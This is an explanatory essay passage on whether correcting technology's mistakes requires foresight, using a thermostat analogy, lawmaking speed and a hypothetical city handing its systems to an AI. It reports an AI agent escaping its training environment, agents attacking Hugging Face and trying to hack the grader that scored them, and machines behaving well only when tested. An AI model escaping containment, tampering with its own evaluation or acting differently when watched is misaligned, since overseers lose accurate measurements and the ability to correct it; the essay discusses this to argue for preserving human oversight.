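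### How much foresight does correction need?

A sceptic could say that people can't know which way to steer technology if they don't know where it leads, and that slowing down may be as bad as speeding up. The usual reply is that people can steer by correcting mistakes. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off.

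OpenAI's conduct in September is a small example. After an agent escaped from its training environment, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on security. To do this, it had to notice the escape, be able to stop, and survive the mistake, but it didn't have to predict that particular escape.

Correction fails if the measurements are corrupted, just as a thermostat fails if something interferes with its thermometer. By Amodei's account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack into the "grader", the program that evaluated their performance. If a machine can change its own test results, or behaves well only when it detects a test, its makers will see good results until it is too late to correct it. Correction therefore requires at least one forecast, that the measurements will stay accurate as the machines improve. The evaluators and the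 monitoring threshold are meant to protect the measurements, but they are useful only if people can still detect deception by a machine more intelligent than they are.

Correction also has to be faster than the thing it corrects, and Amodei doubts that politics is fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If a danger doubles every six months and lawmakers need three years to respond, it will be 64 times as large when the law takes effect. If it doubles only once a year, it will be 8 times as large. Slowing the technology therefore reduces how far ahead lawmakers have to see, and it eases the Collingridge dilemma, in which people see the need for change only when change has become hard. Faster lawmaking would have the same effect, since a danger that doubles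 every six months would grow only eightfold if lawmakers responded in 18 months.

Feedback is of little use against a mistake that nobody survives, and it can also fail when every step looks like an improvement. Suppose a city lets an AI run its traffic lights, then its power supply, then its budget and police. Each change makes life better, so nobody receives a signal that something has gone wrong. After twenty years, nobody may know how to run the city without the AI, and the residents could not take back control even if they wanted to. To prevent this, someone has to notice early that the residents are losing the ability to reverse these changes, and persuade them to give up a real benefit to keep it.

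That requires only limited foresight. The residents could practise running the power supply by hand once a year and find out whether they still can. They don't have to know what the AI will do in fifty years or what the ideal city would be like.
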